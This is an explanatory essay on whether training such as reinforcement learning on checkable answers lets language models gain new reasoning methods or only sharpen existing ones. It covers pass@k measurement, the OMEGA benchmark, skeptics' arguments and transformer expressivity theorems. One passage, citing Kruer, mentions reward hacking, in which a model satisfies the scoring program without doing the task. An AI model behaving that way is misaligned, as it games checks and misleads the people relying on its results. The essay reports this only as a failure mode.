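# Can language models learn new kinds of reasoning, or only get better at familiar ones?

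## What counts as a new kind of reasoning

Large language models produce text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Developers now train them to work through problems in mathematics, programming and science, and researchers disagree about what this training does. Some think it makes a model better at kinds of reasoning it already has, so that it takes the right approach more often and makes fewer mistakes. Others think a model can acquire new ways of reasoning by combining older skills and by trial and error. The answer affects how capable these models can become, because training that only improves existing skills would presumably stop helping once those skills were near perfect.

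Researchers on the two sides disagree partly about the facts and partly because they have not always meant the same thing by "new." A method might be new because no training text contained it, because the model had never produced it, or because no person had thought of it.

### How developers make a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A model can therefore answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, and many of the measurements in this debate depend on this variation.

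Training begins with pre-training. Developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust its weights, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to raise the probability it gives the token that actually came next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, gives the standard objective as maximizing the sum, over all positions in the text, of log P(next token | tokens before it). The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which describes one openly released model, reports using 7.1 trillion tokens for this stage. Pre-training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks.

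Researchers use "base model" in more than one sense. The developers of Instella-MoE added about 100 billion tokens of text heavy in science and reasoning before they reached the version they call "base." Other researchers use the term for whatever model goes into the training stage they are studying, usually one trained only to predict text. The second sense is the useful one for this debate. When someone finds that a base model "already had" a skill, the model may have learned it from reasoning text that its developers deliberately added, not from ordinary web pages.

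Developers next use supervised fine-tuning, training the model on pairs of instructions and good responses. The arithmetic is the same as in pre-training, but the model now learns to predict the response, so it learns by imitation. People or a stronger model can write the responses. Training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning is called distillation, and it can work with as few as 1,000 examples.

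In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which papers call RLVR, the model writes its own attempts and a program scores them. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a well-known recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model produced 16 answers. A program gave a reward for a correct final result (a number that matched the known solution, or code that passed its tests) and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. It then rated each answer against its group:

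rating = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. Ignoring the format reward, a right answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then rates about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each.

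The reward depends only on the finished response, which makes it hard to tell which steps deserve the credit, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. In DeepSeek's version, a detour that happens to appear in a correct answer is reinforced as much as the key idea. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they all have the same reward, so none is above the average and the question contributes nothing to the update. A model therefore has to happen to produce a right answer before this kind of training can make right answers more common.

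DeepSeek first applied the recipe directly to a base model, without any imitation stage, and called the result R1-Zero. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, its average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The released model, R1, was trained in more stages, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, summarizes as imitation, reinforcement, imitation of the reinforced model's best outputs, and reinforcement again. With so many stages, it is difficult to tell which one produced a given skill, so researchers who want to know often turn to simpler cases such as R1-Zero.

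### Chain of thought

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before giving its answer. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next one, so the model can work on a problem in pieces.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then gave a strained justification for each line. A model with a chain of thought worked through the clues, compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as candidates, and answered "coffee bean".

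R1-Zero's chains grew during training to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and they changed in character. In one attempt at an equation with nested square roots, the model squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree polynomial, wrote "Wait, wait," and went back to check the problem from the beginning. DeepSeek had not given it examples of such self-checking, and the company's researchers presented the behavior as emerging from reinforcement learning. But Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found long, reflective chains in the output of other base models too, once they had drawn enough attempts. A visible change in what a model usually writes therefore doesn't establish whether it could have written the same thing before training.

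### Deepening and extending

Deepening means becoming more accurate, faster or more reliable at kinds of problems a model can already sometimes solve. Extending means becoming able to solve problems that need a method the model previously could not carry out or could not find on its own. A model might carry out a method well when a user names it but never use it unprompted.

Papers use different terms for roughly this contrast. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, asks whether reinforcement learning elicits latent abilities or instills new ones. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) contrasts "sharpening" with "discovery." *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) uses "distribution sharpening" for the idea that a trained model's outputs are just a more peaked version of the base model's outputs.

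Suppose a base model uses method A on 60% of its attempts, method B on 39% and method C on 1%. Sharpening in the literal sense could mean, for example, squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100%. A would then rise to about 70%, B would fall to about 30%, and C would nearly vanish at 0.02%. No method D would appear. The model would improve if A is the right method and get worse if C is.

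Reinforcement learning, however, favors whatever earns the reward, common or not. Suppose C is the right method and training raises its use from 1% of attempts to 90%. *Rethinking Sample Polarity* describes sharpening as reweighting correct responses already available to the base model, and by that description this is still sharpening. *Reasoning with Sampling* contrasts sharpening with training that favors reasoning the base model was unlikely to generate, which arguably includes a method that appears once in a hundred attempts. By the definitions above, the change is deepening, since the model could already sometimes solve the problem. It is also a very large improvement, which the phrase "only deepening" can understate.

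"Sometimes" also needs a limit. Yue and colleagues observe that a program choosing tokens at random would produce any correct solution if given an astronomical number of attempts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of writing one particular 100-token solution is 1 in 10^500. Nobody would say that such a program can do mathematics. Anyone claiming that a model "could already" solve something therefore has to specify within how many attempts. Yue and colleagues use realistic numbers, such as 128 or 1,024.

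### New compared with what

The training data is the most obvious reference point and the hardest to use. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's early programming model Codex on 164 problems they wrote by hand, because the public code in its training set already contained solutions to many existing problems. They knew of more than ten public repositories with answers to problems from a single competition website. Researchers use the term "contamination" for test questions leaking into the training data. Newly written questions avoid this, but the *method* needed to answer them may still appear somewhere in several trillion tokens of training text, and hardly anyone can check whether it does.

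Researchers compare a trained model with its base model by sampling many answers from each and seeing which problems became solvable after training. This test doesn't depend on whether a method is common in textbooks.

Comparing models with people sets a different standard. A trick that every mathematics student knows may be missing from a thousand attempts by a base model and common after training, which makes it new only to the model's behavior. Conversely, a model might prove a previously unproved theorem using steps that its base version could have written individually.

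Philosophers and psychologists of creativity had noticed this ambiguity long before. Margaret Boden's *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) distinguishes psychological novelty, an idea that is new to the person who has it, from historical novelty, an idea that nobody has had before. Her more popular essay *Creativity in a Nutshell* gives the example of a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl is still creative even though Shakespeare made the comparison first, unless an adult steered the conversation and supplied the key ideas. A similar doubt always applies to a language model, because its training text may have supplied almost any idea.

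### Boden's three types and the three grades of generalization

Boden also distinguished ways of arriving at a new idea:

- *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas that had little to do with each other, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump.
- *Exploratory* creativity works inside an established style of thinking, with its rules intact, and finds things nobody had noticed there. Boden compares it to turning off the motorway onto a small road that was on the map all along.
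- *Transformational* creativity changes the rules themselves. As long as chemists took organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms, benzene could not be a ring. Kekulé dropped that constraint, and a whole field of chemistry opened up.

Boden admits that the border between the last two is not sharp. Any rule change, however trivial, makes something newly possible, so someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. Researchers have to make the same judgment when they ask whether a model has found a new method or adjusted an old one.

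In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) turned the typology into a mathematics test for language models. They wrote 40 templates that a program can use to generate problems. Each template targets one strategy, and most have adjustable difficulty. They could then train a model on one set of problems and test it on similar problems (in-distribution) and on problems that differ in a specified way (out-of-distribution). These differences define three grades of generalization.

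Exploratory generalization is applying a known method to harder cases of the same problem. In the example from *OMEGA*, the training problem asks how many rectangles fit inside a regular octagon if every side of the rectangle must lie on a side or diagonal of the octagon. The test problem asks the same about a regular dodecagon (twelve sides). The same method solves both. It sorts the sides and diagonals by direction, matches each direction with the one at right angles to it, and counts the ways to pick two lines from each direction that cross at four points inside the figure. The octagon has 4 such pairs of directions and 40 rectangles. The dodecagon is harder only because there is more to keep track of, with 6 pairs and 315 rectangles.

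Compositional generalization is solving a problem by combining methods learned separately. For example, one training problem asks for the greatest common divisor of 21,385 and 2,961, which is 329, and another asks for the real roots of a cubic polynomial. The test problem combines the two by asking for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, x^5 + x^3 − x^2 − 1 and x^4 − 3x^2 − 4. The first factors into (x^2 + 1)(x^3 − 1) and the second into (x^2 + 1)(x^2 − 4), so the answer is x^2 + 1.

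Sun and colleagues wanted tasks in which running one skill after the other would not be enough. This task meets that requirement because the shared factor has no real roots. A model that listed the real roots of each polynomial, as in training, would find 1 for the first and 2 and −2 for the second, and would wrongly conclude that they have no common factor. However, a model could still get the right answer by extending one skill instead of combining two, because Euclid's algorithm, the usual way to find common factors of integers, also works on polynomials without any factoring.

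Transformative generalization is solving a problem by a different method from the one learned for problems of its kind. In training, the model has to count the five-letter words it can form from three c's, two a's and two t's. The natural approach is to split the words by how many c's they have. There are 40 words with three c's, 60 with two and 30 with one, which makes 130. The test problem asks for the number of words of length n when there are n − 1 copies each of three letters. Going case by case takes longer as n grows. A far quicker method is to count all 3^n words without the limits, then subtract the ones that break them. Only three words do, each a single letter repeated n times, so the answer is 3^n − 3.

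*OMEGA*'s test problems are somewhat less ambitious than the names borrowed from Boden suggest. Exploration in Boden's sense can lead to ideas nobody suspected, while the exploratory grade only requires applying the same procedure to a bigger figure. Overcounting and then subtracting the excess is standard school material, and almost certainly appears in any large model's pre-training data. In *OMEGA*'s own training experiments, "new" therefore means new relative to about 1,000 fine-tuning problems. A model that passes the transformative grade has shown that it can drop a tactic it was just rewarded for, which is a useful finding but a smaller achievement than Kekulé's. Sun and colleagues found the clearest gains from reinforcement learning on the exploratory grade.

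### Measuring what a model can reach

Researchers usually compare a model with an earlier version of it using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large k, the measure depends less on how reliably the model solves problems and more on which ones it can solve at all. Codex solved 28.8% of a set of 164 hand-written problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100.

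If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1% and k = 256, that is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 23% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
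| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In practice nobody knows p. It is tempting to estimate it from a sample and put the estimate into the formula, but Chen and colleagues showed that this gives a biased result; on average it comes out too low. Their remedy is to draw n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the number c that are correct, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

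for each problem, then average over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of k-sized selections that contain no correct answer, so the whole expression is, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the intuition, the share of draws with at least one success. Take four attempts of which one is correct, and let k be 2. There are six possible pairs and three of them include the correct attempt, so pass@2 is 0.5. The tempting formula gives 1 − 0.75^2, about 0.44.

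Deepening and extending affect pass@1 and pass@256 differently. If training lifts a problem from the second row of the table to the last, pass@1 rises from 1% to 50%, while pass@256 rises only from 92% to nearly 100%. If the base model had no chance of solving the problem, pass@256 starts at zero, and any rise means that training has extended what the model can solve. Pass@1 alone doesn't show this difference. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that solves every problem on half its attempts. But the first model's pass@256 is also 50%, while the second's is nearly 100%.

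Researchers still argue over the measure's limits. It counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, but a user often cannot tell which attempt that is. When Chen and colleagues gave a further-tuned version of Codex 100 attempts per problem, at least one attempt passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems, but the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability passed for only 44.5%. In mathematics, a wrong argument can end in the right number, so Yue and colleagues checked some of the chains of thought by hand. A score of zero does not prove that a model cannot solve a problem. A model with a true success rate of 1% will fail all 256 attempts about 8% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% will do so more than half the time.

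## The case that training only deepens skills a model already has

People who think training only deepens existing skills usually start from the mistakes strong models make. A model that writes working programs may lose track of six pieces on a small board, or keep losing at tic-tac-toe to the same trick. In 2025 several writers on the forum LessWrong argued that such mistakes show language models have learned to solve a very large number of particular problems, and that little of this carries over to others.

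The broadest statement of the view is *A Bear Case* by Thane Ruthenis (2025), an essay of forecasts. A month later Kaj Sotala (2025), in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, collected examples of models failing at easy tasks. Taylor Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, argued partly from the way the models are built. The blogger Jay Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, defended a similar position after AI had begun to solve famous problems in mathematics. Put together, their arguments run roughly as follows:

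1. A model does well on problems close to ones in its training data, and its ability drops quickly as problems get further away.
2. Hardly anyone knows in detail what the training data contain, so a correct answer to a problem that looks new does not show that the model worked out a new method.
3. A model with a general ability to reason would solve easy problems of kinds it had never practiced.
4. Models fail many such problems, including some that closely resemble problems they can solve.
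5. More training, including reinforcement learning on checkable answers, teaches further tasks one at a time and does not supply the missing general ability.

People who hold this view conclude that training will make models more reliable on the tasks it covers but will not let them find methods for different kinds of problems.

These writers deny that learning one task helps a model much with others. Sotala was certain that training on the tasks he listed would fix every one of the failures, and Kruer grants that the leading companies have a general recipe for teaching a model almost any specific task with a clear measure of success. Teaching a model a task it always failed would count as extending its abilities, so this is not quite the claim that training merely sharpens what a model already does. The stronger claim, that reinforcement learning yields only solutions the base model could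 already reach, rests mainly on pass@k comparisons.

### Ability as scattered points

Many people describe language models as "jagged," strong in some fields and weak in others. The unevenness Ruthenis sees occurs within a single field. A model may be superb at task A and hopeless at the very similar task B, even though, he writes, "any human that can do A will be able to do B." He therefore rejects the reply from the models' defenders that people are uneven too.

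Ruthenis imagines a space of all possible problems, with similar problems close together. He thinks a model's ability covers only separate points in this space and their immediate surroundings, a picture he credits to Cole Wyeth. The points are problems whose solutions appeared in the training data. If the model's ability instead filled one connected region, even an oddly shaped one, it would be reasonable to call the model intelligent in a way unlike ours. Trillions of tokens of text provide so many points that the gaps are hard to notice, and people who underestimate what the data contain mistake recall for generalization. He allows that models generalize somewhat, but much less than people think.

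Ruthenis also suspects that users supply much of the intelligence they see in a model. Someone who brainstorms with a model chooses which suggestions to pursue and interprets vague passages charitably. He claims that a model working alone picks out the good ideas no more often than chance. This claim is hard to reconcile, at least in mathematics, with R1-Zero's large gains on competition problems, since nobody was choosing among its ideas.

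Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, made a related argument about much smaller neural networks in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). Suppose a network learns to copy binary numbers but sees only even ones, such as 0100 and 1110. Given 1111, a person who has seen these examples will answer 1111, but the network will tend to answer 1110. Every even binary number ends in 0, so the network learns to output 0 for the last digit, and what it learns about copying the other digits does not transfer to that one. Marcus concluded that such networks generalize well within the range of their training examples and badly outside it.

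His example explains how a system can appear to have learned a rule when it has not, but it doesn't show that this happens in today's language models. The small network learns a separate set of connections for each digit, whereas a language model applies the same weights at every position in a text and has been trained on many forms of copying.

*Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about language models. The researchers changed details of simple problems while keeping the structure and difficulty the same. A model that had learned the method should do equally well on each version, but performance fluctuated strongly, even in models trained to reason step by step. The researchers suspect that test questions leaking into the training data had inflated standard scores. The result supports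 premise 4 for the models of that period. However, the reasoning models did clearly better than ordinary ones. Unless their training included close copies of these problems, some of what they learned elsewhere must have carried over.

### Easy problems that models failed

Sotala's most detailed example is a sliding puzzle on a three-by-three board with six named pieces and three empty squares. A piece can move into an empty square beside, above or below it. The task is to reach the target arrangement in as few moves as possible.

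| Row | Start | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Sun, Leaf, empty | Snake, Star, Flower |
| Middle | Bell, Snake, Star | empty, Sun, empty |
| Bottom | empty, Flower, empty | Leaf, empty, Bell |

Sun, Snake and Star each have to travel at least two squares, and Leaf, Bell and Flower at least three. That adds up to 15 moves, so no solution can be shorter, and 15-move solutions exist.

Sotala gave the puzzle to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Claude reported checking its work several times, but pieces vanished from its diagrams and reappeared a move later. The other four all moved a piece diagonally at some point. GPT-4.5 said it had considered the puzzle carefully and that the minimum was 30 moves. No legal solution has 30 moves, because each legal move changes the total distance to the target by one, and getting from 15 to 0 in steps of one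 takes an odd number of moves.

The models did better when Sotala first asked in general terms how to find the shortest solution to a puzzle of this type, and they responded by discussing suitable search algorithms. When he then gave Claude the positions, it wrote and ran a program that found a 15-move solution. Claude could therefore carry out the method but had not used it without the general question first. This makes the puzzle weaker evidence that the models lack an ability, because reinforcement learning on checkable answers is well suited to getting a model to choose a method it already has.

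Sotala's other examples came from ordinary use. He told several Claude and GPT models to act as a coach and ask exactly one question at a time, but they kept asking more. Another user repeatedly beat OpenAI's o1 at tic-tac-toe with the same fork, a position that threatens two winning lines at once. When Sotala wrote fiction with Claude, it had two federal agents pose as health inspectors to enter a hospital, although their own legal authority would have got them in. In another story, a character left her jacket in a closet but later touched an item in its pocket. Claude could often correct such a mistake as soon as he pointed it out.

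None of these cases matters much by itself. Sotala expected developers to fix them, and he said in advance that a model passing every one would not change his mind. He argues that everything else the models had learned should have been enough for tasks this easy. Since it was not, he infers that they generalize poorly and would also struggle with problems that are new to everyone.

In a 2024 study he cites, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned models on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The models solved the training puzzles almost perfectly and struggled with slight variations, which fits premise 1. But the fine-tuning also consistently improved their ability to generalize, which counts against premise 5.

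### Templates and insights

Ruthenis and Lunt both offer explanations for failures like these. In a passage quoted by Sotala, Ruthenis says that a person facing a new problem builds a detailed mental model of it and adjusts the model until it fits, while a language model finds the most similar problem it knows, which he calls a template, and fills in the details. He compares these to two ways of filling the area inside a curve. Someone with a pencil can color it in directly, but someone with only cut-out shapes has to assemble a collage, which takes more shapes as the outline gets more complicated.

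Sotala's examples fit this account well. Coaches in transcripts often ask several questions in a row, and investigators in fiction often go undercover. But Ruthenis concedes that a large enough collection of templates would eventually make a model as reliable as a person, so the obstacle is inefficiency rather than a fixed limit. He suggested that the approach might become too inefficient to be worthwhile around the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but models have since gone far beyond that level.

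Ruthenis applies the same account to agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. As a task proceeds, the situation becomes more complicated than any template the model started with, and the model still has to stay on course. In early 2025 he saw software agents break down once a program became complex enough, and game-playing agents get stuck in loops that they escaped only by accident. He argued that larger sets of templates would only postpone the breakdown. But the length of task agents can handle before breaking down has been growing quickly. *4 Scenarios & 2 Modifiers*, an October 2025 essay that takes a similar view, accepts that the length of task agents complete half the time may be doubling every four to seven months. If that continues, it will become hard to tell whether the breakdown has been overcome or only postponed.

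Lunt divides thinking into two kinds. Shallow thinking is recall and step-by-step processing, including arithmetic of any length. Deep thinking happens when the unconscious mind makes a new and useful connection, as in a clever joke or a scientific breakthrough. He believes language models have become much better at shallow thinking but hardly any better at deep thinking.

In a later essay, Lunt makes the distinction more precise. Many valuable problems have too many possible solutions to try them all. Chess has at least 10^120 possible games, but a player who avoids obvious blunders faces something closer to 10^40. Lunt defines deep thinking as the computationally intensive search that discovers the patterns and rules of thumb behind such a reduction, and shallow thinking as using them afterwards. Lunt's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing millions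 of games against itself in three days. Playing a single game with the finished program takes 10 to 100 billion times less computation than training it did.

Lunt argues that language models only use insights that people have already discovered. A model's correct answer cannot easily refute this, because the problem may have been simple, the model may have memorized the solution, or its training data may have included a similar problem that relies on the same key insight.

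Lunt's argument from the design of the models is less convincing. Because a model produces one token at a time, he compares it to a person who must write one word every ten seconds and then forgets everything else about the problem. But in a transformer, the design that most language models use, the calculation for each new token can draw on internal results from all earlier tokens. However, results from later layers can return to earlier layers only through the tokens the model writes. Chain of thought provides that route, though Lunt considers it a poor substitute for a memory that carries over in full.

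The AlphaGo Zero example is also a reason not to extend Lunt's argument to training. Lunt attributes the program's discoveries to the reinforcement learning that trained it, and says that the finished network can only apply them. Developers now use reinforcement learning on language models too, so his argument is mainly about what a finished model can do while its weights stay fixed. It leaves open whether trial and error during training can discover methods that no text contained.

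### The same test applied to people

Some of these premises are true of people too. Nobody can list everything a mathematician has read, so premise 2 applies whenever a person has a clever idea. People also transfer skills less well than they tend to assume. Commenters on Sotala's post pointed out that students rarely apply what they learn at school to a new field unless explicitly prompted, and that people who have learned to solve a puzzle often fail to use the solution when the puzzle's names and appearance change. Another commenter blamed this on schools rather than on human brains.

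One commenter attempted the sliding puzzle in text alone, without drawing pictures or copying and pasting. The commenter tried to move a piece into an occupied square, forgot having moved another, and once confused the current position with the target, but ended with a correct 15-move solution and 80% confidence in it. A puzzle that is easy to see on a board is evidently harder in words, so premise 3 needs care about what counts as "easy." Still, the commenter noticed the mistakes and recovered, while the models Sotala tested presented illegal moves as a finished solution.

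Some defenders of language models compare the models' odd failures to visual illusions. *4 Scenarios & 2 Modifiers* grants the comparison for the sake of argument but replies that the failures are still crippling. A distracted person who looks again will usually spot the error, whereas a model given extra time or a prompt to reflect will often repeat it. This is a good reason not to rely on a model unsupervised, but a weaker reason to think that it cannot learn new methods, since people who fall for illusions learn new methods all the time.

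Lunt estimates that 90% of human thinking is also "glorified autocomplete" and that people differ from models in the other 10%. He admits that he cannot prove this and that he identifies the 10% by intuition, which he formed while using models for programming.

### What would count against the view

Readers began retesting Sotala's puzzles almost at once. OpenAI's o1 and o3 solved the sliding puzzle by writing a search program, and o4-mini-high gave the right number of moves on its first attempt. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro described the right algorithm but did not run it, and reported 23 moves. Later in 2025, the standard version of GPT-5 still lost at tic-tac-toe in the familiar way, but the version that reasons before answering blocked the fork and won. A current model that can run its own code should solve the sliding puzzle easily.

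These successes don't count as evidence under Sotala's rule, but an argument from one of his readers changed his mind. He had been about 70% confident that reasoning models would leave the overall picture unchanged. The reader replied that long training in reasoning was the one place where models could get feedback on errors of this sort. Sotala then thought of habits that such training might teach, such as considering a question from the opposite side or checking whether a draft contradicts something established earlier, and he lowered his confidence to 30% at most. This matters for premise 5 because such habits are useful on almost any task, so if training can teach them, it does more than add tasks one at a time.

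Sotala still expected new models to show puzzling weaknesses on tasks that nobody had trained them for. Any imperfect system would confirm that prediction. A better test would be to write a new set of easy problems of unfamiliar kinds each year and record what share the newest models get wrong. If premise 5 is right, that share should fall only as fast as the training data come to cover more kinds of problem. Sotala's impression was that newer models made fewer of these mistakes.

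Lunt proposed a test that does not depend on knowing what a model was trained on. A program invents a new two-player game with 2^n possible positions. On each turn a player chooses between two moves, and a short set of randomly generated rules determines the next position. The model must decide whether the first player can force a win within a given number of turns. The rules need enough regularity for there to be patterns to discover, but knowing chess or Go should not help. The games must also be too large for a model to solve by writing a program that checks every position. Lunt did not run the test because he thought a language model would obviously fail.

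Ruthenis named a different exception. He did not expect longer chains of thought to lead to mathematics being "solved," but wrote that if they did, it might invalidate the rest of his predictions. In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize, as Simon Willison (2026) reported on his blog. In November Anthropic released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic and OpenAI then each proved on the same day that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Important problems remain open, so mathematics is not solved. But Sotala's forecast that models would keep "failing to produce much in the way of novel results" was wrong in mathematics.

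People who hold this view have an answer, part of which predates these proofs. According to *4 Scenarios & 2 Modifiers*, a model can consider far more material at once than a person can, and recall far more obscure theorems. It might therefore prove by recall and combination what a person could prove only with a new idea, and formal mathematics could become fully automatic without any person or machine inventing a new concept. In August 2026, Schneier wrote in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* that most AI results up to then were either counterexamples or new applications of known techniques. Kruer, writing a week after the Navier–Stokes result, attributed such successes to "fuzzy combinatorial search" and called pure mathematics the best possible case for AI, because the statement of a theorem defines success exactly and software can check the proof. In other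 kinds of work, Kruer argued, small changes to a familiar task still led to outright failure or to reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains that replies of this kind are part of a "neverending shell game" in which skeptics declare each new achievement unsurprising and name the next one as the real test. The charge is unfair to Sotala, who stated beforehand which successes he would discount. It is more justified against anyone who treated solving mathematics as a serious test in early 2025 and now treats it as a special case. If combining known methods is enough to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, then describing a model's work as "only" recombination is no longer much help in predicting what it will be unable to do.

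## The case that models can acquire new kinds of reasoning

People who think that models can acquire new kinds of reasoning often agree that models recombine what they have learned, but they don't think this limits them much. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, recalled in *Nature* that a year earlier people had suspected a "fundamental obstruction" that would keep language models from ever going beyond their training data. Bubeck now expects AI to make original contributions on its own eventually, as Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*

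The case for this view combines three independent claims: that nothing in a transformer's design stops it from carrying out an unfamiliar method, that most new methods are combinations of old ones, and that trial and error can find methods no person has demonstrated. Someone could accept, for instance, that a transformer could carry out a method but doubt that training would ever find it.

### What the design of a transformer permits

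A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A longer input adds parallel calculation within each layer but doesn't add layers. This seriously limits transformers on tasks where each step depends on the result of the previous one. Suppose someone puts five marked cups in a row, rearranges them repeatedly, and describes each rearrangement. Under a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer can give the final order for arbitrarily long descriptions if it must answer immediately. A model that writes down the new order after each rearrangement can do so, because each step is easy.

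Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that how much a chain of thought adds in general depends on its length. In the table, n is the length of the input, and the examples of what transformers cannot do rest on standard conjectures.

| Steps written before the answer | What transformers can compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most what circuits of fixed depth can | Cannot follow the cups |
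| About log n | At most what a computer with about log n of memory can | Cannot tell whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| About n | Any task that requires remembering only which of a fixed number of states one is in, and some others | Can follow the cups |
| Any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems in P, those a conventional computer can solve in that kind of time | Can solve systems of linear equations |

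The proof of the last row constructs a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer adds up the recorded moves to find the current position on the tape, then finds the most recent token that records a symbol written there. The chain of thought therefore stores the information that the machine would keep on its tape. The construction assumes a slight change to the usual transformer design and an idealized form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses information from earlier tokens.

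This result strengthens the reply to Lunt's argument from the design, since a model can carry out a long calculation if it writes down what it will need. But it may have to write a lot. The street-network problem has a known solution in about n² steps, which would take on the order of a million tokens for an input of a thousand.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied what a transformer can still do without the content of its chain. The researchers trained small transformers on a version of the cup problem with 60 possible arrangements. With a chain, the models gave the right answer at every length tested, up to 128 rearrangements. Erasing the chain just before the answer reduced accuracy to 1 in 60, the same as guessing. Erasing the chains of much larger open models lowered their accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems. The paper also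 proves that any transformer must use its chain for all step-by-step work beyond what a fixed number of passes can do. For problems that need such work, learning a new way to reason therefore means learning to write a different kind of chain.

These theorems show what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights. Merrill and Sabharwal chose their weights by hand, and they warn that their positive results do not imply that a model can learn to use intermediate steps well. The negative results do apply to trained models, since training cannot make a transformer do what no transformer can do. The theorems also cover only problems for which an efficient method exists. Nobody knows an efficient general method for finding proofs, so a model that could run any efficient algorithm might still be unable to find the proof it needed.

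*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) summarizes a later theoretical result on how many examples a learner needs. The number grows only with the logarithm of the reasoning chain's length if the examples show every intermediate step, but generally in proportion to the length if they show only final answers. Going from 10 steps to 1,000 would then require about three times as many examples in the first case and 100 times as many in the second. But having enough examples does not guarantee that a model will learn from them through ordinary training. Pengmei and Mavromatis (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, trained transformers on symbolic tasks and found that worked steps sped up learning but did not overcome the difficulty of harder tasks, such as finding the items that two lists have in common.

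### New methods as combinations of familiar ones

The software writer Jon Udell, quoted in Willison (2024), says that most creative acts combine known ideas and methods in new ways. *Hypothesis* (2026), a post on the blog 4gravitons, similarly describes people in science and art as shuffling existing ideas more or less at random and then filtering the results through experience. If that is right, a system that combines skills freely doesn't need a separate faculty for new reasoning. Neither writer draws that conclusion, and both expect language models to have trouble producing anything truly novel.

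Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026), in *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis*, are more confident. They think current models already have most of the abilities they need and that people use them badly. Software could split an unfamiliar task into familiar pieces and give each piece to a separate run of the model. They acknowledge that this works only if the model also knows how to split up the task.

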